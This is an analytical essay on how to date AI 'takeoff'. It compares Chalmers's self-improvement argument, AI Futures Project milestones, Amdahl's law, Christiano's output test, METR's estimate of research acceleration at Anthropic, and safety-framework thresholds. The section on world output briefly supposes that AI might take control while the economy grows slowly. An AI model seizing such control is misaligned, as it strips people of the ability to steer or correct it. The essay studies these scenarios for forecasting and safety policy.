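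The argument compares systems on *G* and, separately, on *H*. It doesn't require deciding which system is more intelligent overall, so a system could be bad at most things and still start the process. Chalmers notes that the process might even start with a system far below human level overall, though he isn't sure such a system could improve itself in this way.

The argument depends most on premise 2. If a 10% gain in *G* led only to a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on, the total gain would never exceed about 21%. Chalmers considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious obstacle of this kind, but finds proportionate gains plausible. He suggests that the difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person is fairly small, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person would have designed nothing important. He also concedes that whether the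 premise holds depends on the units, because it can be true on one scale and false on a logarithmic version of it.

Premise 3 is the weak one for dating takeoff because it sets no limit on how far *H* can lag behind *G*. Chalmers mentions a case in which *H* rises 100-fold only when *G* has risen 1,000-fold. If *G* grows 10% a generation, that takes 73 generations, 24 more than *G* needs for its own 100-fold rise. Each *H* could have a different lag, so the argument gives one clear date for *G* and a range of later dates for other abilities.

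### From automated coder to superintelligence

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group around Daniel Kokotajlo, has turned this argument into a series of milestones. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) tracks two skills in detail, coding and research taste. Research taste is the ability to choose research directions, pick experiments and learn from the results.

| Milestone | Standard |
|---|---|
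| Automated Coder | The leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | Has the research taste of the top human researcher and can fully automate research on AI software |
| Superintelligent AI Researcher | Leads the company's top researcher by twice as much as that person leads the median researcher |
| Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI | At least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
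| Artificial Superintelligence | Leads the best people by twice as much as they lead the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks |

The group's older forecasts started from a "superhuman coder", a slightly higher bar than the Automated Coder. The table's definition of the Automated Coder is from 2026. Under it, the AI can be worse than the engineers at a few kinds of coding, as long as its other strengths mean the company would still rather keep the AI than the engineers. But the AI can't be useless at any essential task, because nobody would be left to do it.

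Chess shows roughly how high the last bar is. A player needs a rating of 2500 to become a grandmaster. If we use that as the median professional's rating, Magnus Carlsen's peak of 2882 is 382 points above the median, and the bar for superintelligence is 2882 + 2 × 382 = 3646. The best program in July 2020 had a rating of 3558, so by this standard the chess takeoff was not quite over.

In December 2025, Eli Lifland, one of the group's forecasters, gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would follow the Automated Coder within a year and a 60% chance within three. The model's figures, using his settings, were 26% and 43%. His estimates were higher partly because the model leaves out AI's effects on chip design, chip production and the wider economy. In some simulations the last stage, from Superhuman AI Researcher to superintelligence, took months, while in others progress stalled until the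 company got more computing power.

In mid-2026, the AI Futures Project revised its takeoff model, which now gives very fast takeoffs a lower probability. The revised model accounts for the fact that better training software improves AI only after someone has used it to train a new AI model. Kokotajlo and Lifland still expect a faster takeoff than the model predicts. All these forecasts assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible.

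The start date has also moved. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028. The mid-2026 revision adds a simple estimate of this date based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. Kokotajlo's median estimates are that uplift is now 2, that uplift minus 1 doubles every five months, and that the Automated Coder arrives at an uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

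The predicted date is sensitive to the present uplift, which is hard to measure. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thinks is too low because developers who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. In an Anthropic staff survey from April 2026, the average answer was 4. With the same doubling time and end point, the Automated Coder is 33 months away if today's uplift is 1.2 and 13 months away if it is 4.

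### The parts of AI research

AI systems are also better at some parts of AI research than others. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) measures how well the company's agents do the work its researchers give them. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports the estimated share of tasks that agents completed without human help.

| Task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
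|---|---|---|
| Research tasks that take a person 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Research tasks that take a person 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Monitoring training runs | | 79% |
| Writing the code that serves models to users | | 25% |

As The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) points out, the mix of tasks changed, so some of the improvement since March may come from researchers getting better at choosing what to delegate. The figures also cover only delegated work, so a task that no sensible researcher would give to an agent doesn't count as a failure.

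The evidence on research taste is mixed. OpenAI's researchers criticized their agents' judgment, and when asked about specific ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, they credited people. But they said OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had helped produce key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out about two months later. The AI Futures Project mentions early results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans at research taste on tasks with verifiable answers. But when AI designed evaluations for METR's staff, they found none of them useful. Taste on checkable problems and taste on open-ended ones may be separate skills, which AI could match experts at on different dates.

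Owen (2026) answers no in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, a report for Epoch AI, based on early evidence from a test called InnovationEval. That answer is little help in judging how close AI is to automating AI R&D, since a lab could hand nearly all of one kind of research work to AI while another kind still needs people.

Dating takeoff by ability at AI research was meant to avoid combining skills, but it still requires combining the skills used in research. It has an advantage over averaging everything AI can do, because research has an output, so the weight of each skill depends on how much faster research goes when AI takes over that skill. There is a formula for that speedup.

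### Amdahl's law

In 1967, the computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out that adding processors to a computer speeds up only the part of a program that they can share. The same arithmetic applies to any job:

*S* = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Here *p* is the share of the original working time that gets faster, *s* is how many times faster it gets, and *S* is the speed-up of the whole job. If 90% of the work becomes ten times as fast, the whole job becomes 5.3 times as fast. If that 90% becomes instant, the whole job becomes only ten times as fast, because the other 10% takes as long as before. If 99% becomes instant, the whole job becomes 100 times as fast.

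Coding uplift overstates the effect on research because coding is only part of the work. If coding takes half of a project's time, making coding 20 times as fast makes the whole project only 1.9 times as fast.

The formula also shows how the tasks that agents do worst come to make up most of the remaining work. Suppose a team spends half its time monitoring training runs and half writing serving code. If agents instantly do 79% of the monitoring and 25% of the coding, with no time lost on their failures, the team needs 48% of its original hours and works about twice as fast. Serving code then grows from half of the team's work to 78%. In practice the gain would be smaller, because somebody has to find and fix the agents' mistakes.

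Measured speed-ups are modest. *My picture of the present in AI* (2026) estimates that AI made research engineering at the leading companies about 1.4 times as fast at the start of 2026 and about 1.6 times as fast by spring. AI would have to do 37.5% of the work instantly to produce a speed-up of 1.6. Anthropic instead measures the share of its research and development in which Claude does most of a task from a broad prompt. That share rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August, according to The Rundown AI. If that 26% had become instant, Anthropic's research and development would have been 1.35 times as fast overall. However, Claude was working under human supervision, and the measure relies partly on Claude's own ratings. METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving nearly twice as fast as before, which is a larger speed-up but of the same order.

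The weakest-skill rule also applies within AI research, because by Amdahl's law the tasks AI can't speed up limit how much research as a whole can speed up. The Superhuman AI Researcher makes human researchers obsolete, so it can't arrive until AI can do, or do without, the last thing they are needed for. Unlike under the original rule, partial automation matters here, because it speeds up research before that date.

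### Working around the gaps

Amdahl's law assumes that people keep doing the same work in the same proportions. A lab that can write code quickly can choose research that needs more code and less of whatever is still slow. Lifland gives this as one reason to expect a faster takeoff than the model predicts, because a lab with vast amounts of AI labor could move to research that depends less on experiments.

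Suppose a lab can run two kinds of project. A large one takes five days of coding and five days of waiting for experiments, and produces one unit of progress. A small one takes nine days of coding and one day of waiting, and produces half a unit. While people write the code, both take ten days and the large projects are twice as productive. Once coding is instant, a large project takes five days and produces 0.2 units a day, while a small one takes one day and produces 0.5. A lab that kept running large projects would make progress twice as fast as before, as Amdahl's law predicts, but one that switched to small projects would make progress five times as fast.

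This is a good reason not to treat the limit for today's research as permanent. But both kinds of project still involve waiting, and how long depends on chips. A lab can't run a hundred small experiments at once if it has the computing power for ten. In the AI Futures model, further progress in automating coding matters less as the company runs short of computing power for experiments.

The agents are also expensive to run. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, at list prices, and Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that some used up to $23,000. If the same chips run both agents and experiments, every extra agent leaves less computing power to test its ideas. Some steps also have to happen in order, however many agents there are. One AI Futures forecaster gives a 25% chance that such bottlenecks, which the model doesn't include,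 would make the step from Automated Coder to AI that matches top experts take at least six months.

Better research taste is a way around a shortage of chips, because it gets more progress from each experiment. Lifland estimates that a top researcher's taste is worth about four times the median researcher's. If AI's taste kept improving, progress might keep accelerating with no extra chips, which the AI Futures Project calls a "taste-only singularity". That would require taste to improve faster than new ideas become harder to find. Chalmers's worry about diminishing returns is similar. The case for a very fast takeoff therefore depends mostly on research taste, and there is much less evidence for AI's taste than for its coding ability.

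### The research rule in the invented example

In the invented example, long projects can stand in for AI research. The system reaches human level at them in year 10 and the superhuman line in year 13, so takeoff lasts three years. At the end of takeoff, the system scores 19.5 in recall, 10.5 in mathematics and 3 in long projects, but −1.5 in dexterity. It is still worse than a typical adult at using its hands, and it doesn't reach human level in dexterity until year 16.

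The weakest-skill rule gave the same dates as the research rule when the list left out dexterity, but only because long projects happened to be the slowest of the other three skills. If mathematics had lagged until year 20, the weakest-skill rule would have dated takeoff to when mathematics caught up, but the research rule would still have given years 10 to 13.

In the example so far, each skill improves at its own steady pace regardless of the others, so research isn't decisive. To add feedback from research, suppose that once AI reaches human level at it, in year 10, every skill starts to improve ten times as fast.

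| Event | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Research superhuman | Year 13 | 4 months after year 10 |
| Dexterity human-level | Year 16 | 7 months after year 10 |
| Dexterity superhuman | Year 22 | 14 months after year 10 |

Research becomes superhuman much sooner, but at that point dexterity is still at −1.5. Speeding up every skill by the same factor changes the dates but not their order. For dexterity to reach human level by the end of takeoff, dexterity progress would have to speed up at least twice as much as research progress.

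The feedback makes the choice of rule less important. Without it, the weakest-skill rule dates the end of takeoff nine years later than the research rule does, but with it the two dates are less than 11 months apart. So if AI research speeds up everything else by a large factor, most of the disagreement about when takeoff ends shrinks to months.

### Whether other skills follow

Chalmers treats the link between *G* and other abilities as an open question, though he suspects that enough abilities would rise for the result to be interesting. He points out that someone who is better at designing systems may be no happier, but may well be better at designing happy systems. So *G* only has to bring the ability to create systems with *H*, not *H* itself. An AI researcher without hands could improve dexterity by designing a better robot, or better software for one.

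Dating takeoff by ability at AI research is also useful if AI's abilities are "contingent" in Epoch AI's sense, meaning they rise together only because developers work on all of them. Progress on coding would then not by itself improve a neglected skill. But a company with plenty of AI researchers could assign some of them to neglected skills, which would catch up after a delay. This method doesn't require a single general ability behind the test scores, but it does require somebody to direct research at each lagging skill.

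Directing research at a skill helps only if researchers can tell whether a change improved it. A team of AI researchers could run thousands of experiments on a coding model overnight and score them automatically. Making Mollick's literature course more enjoyable would be harder. The team could use people's reactions as a score, but faster coding wouldn't shorten the time needed to collect them.

Household robots still fail at most real tasks, even though AI has become very good at much of AI research. Improving the robots requires testing them on real objects and building them in factories. Lifland notes that automating hardware research and production takes longer than automating software research, though he thinks it might make a substantial difference within a year.

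In the invented example with feedback, suppose that half of the work on dexterity is building and testing robots, and that AI can't speed up that half. By Amdahl's law, the rate of progress in dexterity could then at most double, however fast the rest of the work became. From year 10, dexterity would reach human level no earlier than year 13 and the superhuman line no earlier than year 16. AI would have become superhuman at research within the first four months of year 10, so the end dates would again be more than five years apart.

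The AI Futures milestones avoid this problem by defining superintelligence as being far ahead at virtually all *cognitive* tasks. Even for those tasks, the group describes its conversion from research ability to general ability as "very rough", and the decisive-skill rule depends on that conversion for any conclusion about skills other than research.

The premise that other skills improve along with ability at AI research can be tested as AI takes over more research. If it is true, skills clearly outside AI research, such as robots' success at housework, should also start to improve faster. If coding and mathematics speed up while those skills improve at their old pace, a date for superhuman AI research would be of little use in predicting when AI will be superhuman at anything else.

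## Measuring speed without a human-level date

The average, share, weakest-skill and decisive-skill rules all need a date on which AI reaches some human standard. Several other proposals instead measure how fast the economy or AI itself is changing, or set a separate warning threshold for each ability that could cause serious harm.

### World output

The best-known of these proposals comes from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, whose *Takeoff speeds* (2018) calls takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. Takeoff is fast if the one-year doubling starts before a four-year doubling is complete. He expected the same pattern at lower growth rates, with an eight-year doubling before a two-year one.

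At 3% growth a year, output doubles in about 23 years. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year takes 100%. The table shows two invented economies that both start at 100 and double in year 5.

| Year | Gradual economy: growth | Output | Sudden economy: growth | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 105 | 3% | 103 |
| 2 | 10% | 116 | 3% | 106 |
| 3 | 20% | 139 | 3% | 109 |
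| 4 | 50% | 208 | 10% | 120 |
| 5 | 100% | 416 | 100% | 240 |

The gradual economy has a slow takeoff because it has already doubled by the end of year 4, while the sudden economy has a fast one because it has grown by only 20% when its explosive year begins. "Slow" is relative, since output in the gradual economy quadruples in five years, but its people get several years of extraordinary growth as a warning.

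Christiano expected a slow takeoff because it is easier to build a slightly worse version of something than the thing itself. He therefore expected someone to build AI slightly worse than AGI first, and that AI would change the world almost as much. He thought AI that could produce 50% annual economic growth would probably arrive years before AI that could produce 100%. AI Impacts, which finds the usual criteria for takeoff ambiguous, has applied the test to economic history as far back as 10,000 BC.

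The forum post *A slow takeoff might still look fast* shows how little can separate a slow takeoff from a fast one. Suppose AI can replace human workers completely, so that world output is human output plus AI output, and AI output triples every year. Total output first doubles within a year when AI goes from matching human output (1 + 1 = 2) to producing three times as much (1 + 3 = 4). Four years before the start of that doubling, AI was producing about 1% of human output. Total output therefore nearly doubles over those four years, and a little growth in human output takes it past double, so takeoff barely counts as slow. If AI output quadruples every year instead, the one-year doubling starts when AI produces half of human output. Total output grows by only about 50% in the four years before that, so takeoff is fast.

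Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that revenue at the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. But AI revenue is still tiny next to world output, and its growth could slow a great deal before AI produces nearly as much as people do.

Output has an advantage over the other measures because prices combine AI's skills and nobody has to choose weights. But prices also bring back something like the weakest-skill rule. Suppose people spend half their money on things AI can make and half on things it can't. If AI makes its half ten times cheaper, the same income buys about 1.8 times as much of everything. If AI makes its half ten thousand times cheaper, the income still buys only about twice as much, so AI's strongest skills could improve a thousandfold with little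 effect on the output statistics.

Daniel Kokotajlo objects that growth is the wrong thing to watch. He cares most about the point of no return, after which people can no longer change how things go with AI. That point could come well before or well after growth speeds up, and he thinks before is more likely. Companies often have to spend time and money reorganizing before a new technology pays off, so output may dip at first. In the worst case, AI might take control while the economy is still growing at 5% a year. Output would then never double in a year, and Christiano's test could not classify the takeoff.

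Christiano thought economic growth was a good guide to AI's other effects, including military advantage. That is plausible if companies and governments are free to use each new system as soon as it appears. But a developer may keep its best model to itself, or superintelligence may follow useful AI so quickly that the economy has no time to double. Kokotajlo's objection seems right for anyone who wants a warning, because nobody can be sure that takeoff is fast until the year of explosive growth is over, even though a slow takeoff can be identified in time to be useful.

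### How fast AI is improving

Measuring AI's own progress avoids the delay between an ability and its economic effects. A rate needs only two measurements and the time between them. If a time horizon grows from *h*₁ to *h*₂ over *T* months, then

doubling time = *T* / log₂(*h*₂/*h*₁)

The time horizon rose from about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 to 12 hours for Opus 4.6 in two and a half months, a doubling time of two months. But the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 is wide, and its ends give doubling times of 30 months and 20 days. Two models are too few to measure a trend, so METR fits one through many models. In METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019, and faster in the most recent data. On a separate set of real software tasks, it doubled in under three months.

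Measuring how fast AI improves avoids some of the problems with measuring how capable it is. If METR's human baselines were wrong by the same factor for every task, all the horizons would be wrong by that factor, but the doubling time would stay the same. Measuring the rate also doesn't require deciding whether a 12-hour horizon counts as human-level.

Rates still depend on the choice of scale. A horizon that doubles every seven months grows steadily if measured in doublings but accelerates if measured in hours. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, a forum post, argues that every common measure has this problem. If someone's chance of beating another person on a mathematics test rises from 50% to 73% and then to 88%, they haven't necessarily gained one unit of mathematical ability each time. The post suggests that a shared flaw in measurement might explain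 why both the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and time horizons appeared to speed up in 2024.

The ECI's growth rate nearly doubled, but Epoch AI found an acceleration of only 40% in time horizons. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures and compared how well each curve predicted later results. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three measures: the ECI, time horizons and a mathematics index. The best fit gave reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, a separate trend two to three times as steep as that of other models. Several other accelerating curves also did well, so the exact growth rate remains uncertain.

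The fourth measure, from a coding test called WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. The test allows five attempts and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers hadn't trained their models for those conditions, though it had only about a year of earlier data to compare with. The three measures that sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Work that is harder to check may not have sped up as much.

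### The estimate for Anthropic

The strongest recent evidence comes from METR, which had unusual access to Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen of its staff and took no payment. On the main measure, Anthropic's own version of the ECI (AECI), scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had earlier fitted a trend of about 13.6 points a year to its best models up to Claude Opus 4.6, and 1.9 times that rate would be about 26 points a year.

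Other reasonable ways of analyzing the benchmarks give anything from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from every developer brings the estimate down to 1.4. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. Overall, METR thinks the true figure could be near 1.3 or 3.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, explains that someone looking only at released models could see a one-off jump when Claude Mythos appeared and no change in the rate of progress. Anthropic's unreleased models made that reading untenable. So outsiders can calculate a rate correctly and still have one that is out of date.

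METR guesses that AI's help with research accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. The public can't check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Many of the redacted figures also had more than one plausible interpretation, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine them.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much faster researchers must be working to double the overall rate. Progress comes from larger training runs and from better algorithms. If the two contribute equally and training runs grow at their old pace, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the total. If algorithms contribute two-thirds, 2.5 times is enough. Better algorithms in turn take both labor and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally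 and computing power is fixed, the rate goes up with the square root of labor:

speed-up in labor = (speed-up in algorithms)²

Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra puts the speed-up in algorithms at two- to threefold, which requires four to nine times as much labor. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra's rough estimate is ten times as much labor today. Anthropic's staff informally put the figure at about twelve times.

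Different parts of a single company's work can speed up by very different amounts, so anyone who quotes a speed-up has to say what is getting faster. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025, while its models were improving perhaps twice as fast.

The restriction to "well-specified tasks" is also important. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that much of METR's evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it is unclear how far the result applies to messier work. In the invented example, suppose AI's help doubles the pace of recall and mathematics but doesn't speed up long projects or dexterity. An index built from the first two skills would show the pace of progress doubling, while the average of all four would rise about 1.7 times as fast. Dexterity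 would still reach human level in year 16.

A rate also measures only how fast AI is moving, not how far it has to go. Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Getting that date from a rate requires deciding where superintelligence lies on the scale, and using a rate was supposed to avoid that decision.

### A threshold on the rate

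Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for dramatic acceleration based on its rate of progress. Cotra describes two conditions for meeting it. First, Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to AI research. Second, the cause must plausibly be AI automating that research, not more computing power or other inputs. The threshold compares Anthropic's progress with its own past, so it doesn't require a date for human-level AI.

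This fixed a weakness in Anthropic's earlier reasoning. METR (2026) had objected in May that the company's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. A company that waits for full automation may miss the most important changes that come before it.

The new threshold was also blurry. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less sure, with a central estimate just below two and a statement that exceeding two was plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but said they might already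 have crossed the threshold. In early November, Cotra interpreted METR's findings as showing that Anthropic had crossed it. On November 10, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed.

The people who thought Anthropic had crossed the line disagreed by about four months, a small gap compared with the years that separate the dates for human-level AI. But this agreement depends on using Anthropic's data. The estimate of 1.4, which uses every developer's models, would put the company well short of the line.

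### A threshold for each dangerous ability

The acceleration threshold is one of several. AI companies' safety frameworks, which set out the precautions they will take as models get stronger, have separate thresholds for abilities such as helping to make biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks and automating AI research. Anthropic's framework has one threshold for help with known chemical or biological weapons and a higher one for help with novel ones. When a model reaches a threshold, the company is supposed to add the precautions for that ability, whatever the model's other skills.

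In the invented example, suppose a government decides that level −1 in long projects is enough for serious cyberattacks and that level −2 in dexterity is enough for dangerous laboratory work. AI reaches the first threshold in year 9 and the second in year 12. Faster progress in recall or adding a new skill to the list wouldn't change either date. Both thresholds are below human level, since a system doesn't have to match a typical adult to be dangerous.

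This is the most practical of the alternatives, because each date comes with something to do.

But dangerous abilities also combine several skills, as in Morris and colleagues' example of a complex attack. Whoever writes the threshold has to decide how much strength in one skill can make up for weakness in another, which is the same problem of combining skills on a smaller scale. It is easier to solve here because an attack either works or doesn't, and testers can try it under controlled conditions. Thresholds also cover only dangers that someone has thought of.

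A still simpler rule, which needs no test of ability, is to wait a fixed time before using a new model for AI research. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, quotes a promise by Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that for the first 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, the company will not use that model for research on making future AI more capable. Häggström finds this hopelessly inadequate. If AI needs six more generations once it is improving itself, as he supposes for the sake of argument, the waits add up to 84 days. The rule's weakness is the length of the wait, and a longer one would work in the same way. The rule requires only a judgment about whether a model advances the frontier, which is usually much easier than judging whether it is human-level.

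### Whether the milestone matters

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that a better-defined milestone would be worth having. In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), they argue that no threshold of ability will bring sudden effects, so businesses, governments and safety researchers would have no reason to do anything differently if a company announced that it had built AGI.

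They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, whose explosion was unmistakable and changed the world at once. They expect that AGI can't be observed directly, because no particular level of ability is special, and that its effects won't be immediate, because they depend on how people use it.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about effects rests on diffusion, the spread of a technology through the economy. Electricity, computers and the internet all took decades to spread, because companies had to develop products, train workers and reorganize, and governments had to write new laws. Workers also adapt by moving to tasks that machines haven't taken over. On safety, they distinguish capability, how well a system solves the tasks it is given, from power, what people allow it to do. Proving theorems is a capability, while ordering materials and directing experiments are powers. People can refuse to give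 a system power however capable it is.

They also sort definitions of AGI into three kinds and find a fatal flaw in each. Definitions based on economic impact describe the state of the world more than the AI, so nobody can test in a laboratory whether an AI meets them. Definitions based on humanlike inner workings are hard to check, and, as Grace also warned, the effects may come before any AI meets them. Definitions based on benchmarks encourage developers to build systems that pass the tests without being useful.

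The case for slow diffusion is strong for hospitals and construction sites but much weaker for AI research, because the company that builds a new model can start using it the same day. If METR is right, AI was substantially speeding up Anthropic's research within about a year and a half of the essay. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that they could be wrong about self-improvement and that early warning systems for it are important, but that definitions of AGI don't help, since AGI and self-improvement could each come without the other. That seems correct, and it favors dating takeoff by AI research rather than by general ability.

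The distinction between capability and power is useful, but it depends on people withholding power from capable AI systems. Companies already let agents run code and direct other agents for days at a time, because much of the agents' value comes from working this way.

*Taboo “human-level intelligence”*, a forum post, recommends dropping the phrase because it makes intelligence sound like a single quantity and invites two bad arguments. One is to dismiss an AI for being unable to invent salsa recipes, even though it explains jokes well. The other is to compare AI with the best expert in every field, a standard no person meets. The phrase may also lead people to think that the danger starts when AI becomes conscious.

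One commenter on the post suggested asking instead about AI that could automate scientific and technological progress, which amounts to a decisive-skill rule. Another defended the phrase for hypothetical discussions, as a name for systems that are neither obviously worse nor obviously better than people overall. That commenter conceded that no such system may ever exist, since AI might always be clearly worse at some things and clearly better at others.

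That possibility is the best reason to avoid calling a particular system "about human-level." A description such as "better than most doctors at reading X-rays, worse than a child at folding towels" is longer but much more informative.

### Specialists instead of generalists

Another proposal keeps a goal for AI but does not require generality. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) deny that people are general. Evolution made humans good at what they needed for survival, and they overlook the rest. Magnus Carlsen, the usual example of human brilliance at chess, plays badly by the standards of ordinary chess programs.

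Goldfeder and colleagues recommend aiming for Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI), meaning AI that can learn to exceed people at anything people can do, and can also learn useful tasks that people can't. They would measure progress by how quickly a system learns a new skill, rather than by a checklist, because the list of possible skills never ends.

They give several reasons for favoring specialized systems. According to the "no free lunch" theorem, no learning method works best on every possible problem, so a method does well only by making assumptions that suit its target. Limited energy and computing power go further on fewer tasks. Training one model on many tasks can make it worse at some of them when the tasks compete for the same parts of the model. AlphaFold made its breakthrough by concentrating on predicting protein shapes. They doubt that a system that had to both predict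 protein shapes and fold laundry would match a specialist at either.

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk have replied that this kind of argument confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. In their view, the brain is general because it could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real people have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

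Both sides have a point, but the theorem doesn't fully support the paper's argument because it covers every possible problem, including endless ones with no pattern to learn. The problems people care about share much of their structure, and a system can be good at a wide range of them without being good at everything. Recent experience also counts against a strong preference for specialists. One general model, Claude Fable 5.2, has produced work as different as a business plan and an operating system. A general system can also use specialized ones. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that an AI agent asked to play chess can download a chess program. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that a system may look general from outside while passing tasks to specialized parts inside.

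SAI is hard to use for dating takeoff because learning speed, like skill, is uneven across tasks. A system may learn new mathematics in an hour and need months to learn to fold towels. Someone still has to combine these speeds, and because the definition covers *any* task people can do, the result depends on the slowest one. The definition also doesn't say how to judge which tasks outside human ability are useful. SAI works better as advice about what to build than as an event that could be dated.

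### Vague up close

In June 2026, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving compared human-level AI to the Bay Area, which is a clear destination from far away even though nobody up close can say exactly where it begins.

The invented example supports this. Fifty years before year 0, any sensible rule puts human-level AI 50 to 66 years away, which is useful to know. In year 8, the same rules put it anywhere from eight years ago to eight years ahead. When Bostrom wrote in 2014, "human-level" was a reasonable term for something distant. It is much less useful in late 2026, when experts using different definitions can disagree about whether AI has already reached that level.

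The 16-year uncertainty about when takeoff starts is small next to a wait of 50 years, but it is large next to a takeoff that may last only a few years. Looking at the example from further away doesn't narrow the range of possible takeoff lengths. Irving's comparison is therefore a good defense of "human-level" as a distant target, but it doesn't justify measuring takeoff from the date AI reaches that level.

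People sometimes need a fixed cutoff anyway. The law grants adult rights on a particular birthday, although people mature gradually. In 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel would verify any declaration of AGI, because parts of their contract depended on it. Forecasting questions need a rule for deciding who was right. Metaculus defines parity between human and machine intelligence by exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science, and a physics graduate commenting on the forum post wasn't confident of passing that test. Such a cutoff works as long as everyone knows it is a convention, but it causes trouble when people assume that something else must also happen on that date.

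The phrase "human-level AI" still has meaning, even though critics have shown that it has no exact date. They have also made a good case that crossing any particular line would not by itself transform the economy. *The Relativity of AGI*, one of the harshest criticisms, calls unqualified claims about AGI "not false but undefined". It allows claims that specify the tasks, how often each comes up, how to score them and what resources the system may use. Even then, a small change in the mix of tasks can turn a pass into a failure.

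Like "tall", "human-level" still has clear cases, but AI in late 2026 isn't one of them. Anyone who calls it human-level should say which skills they are counting and how they combine them.
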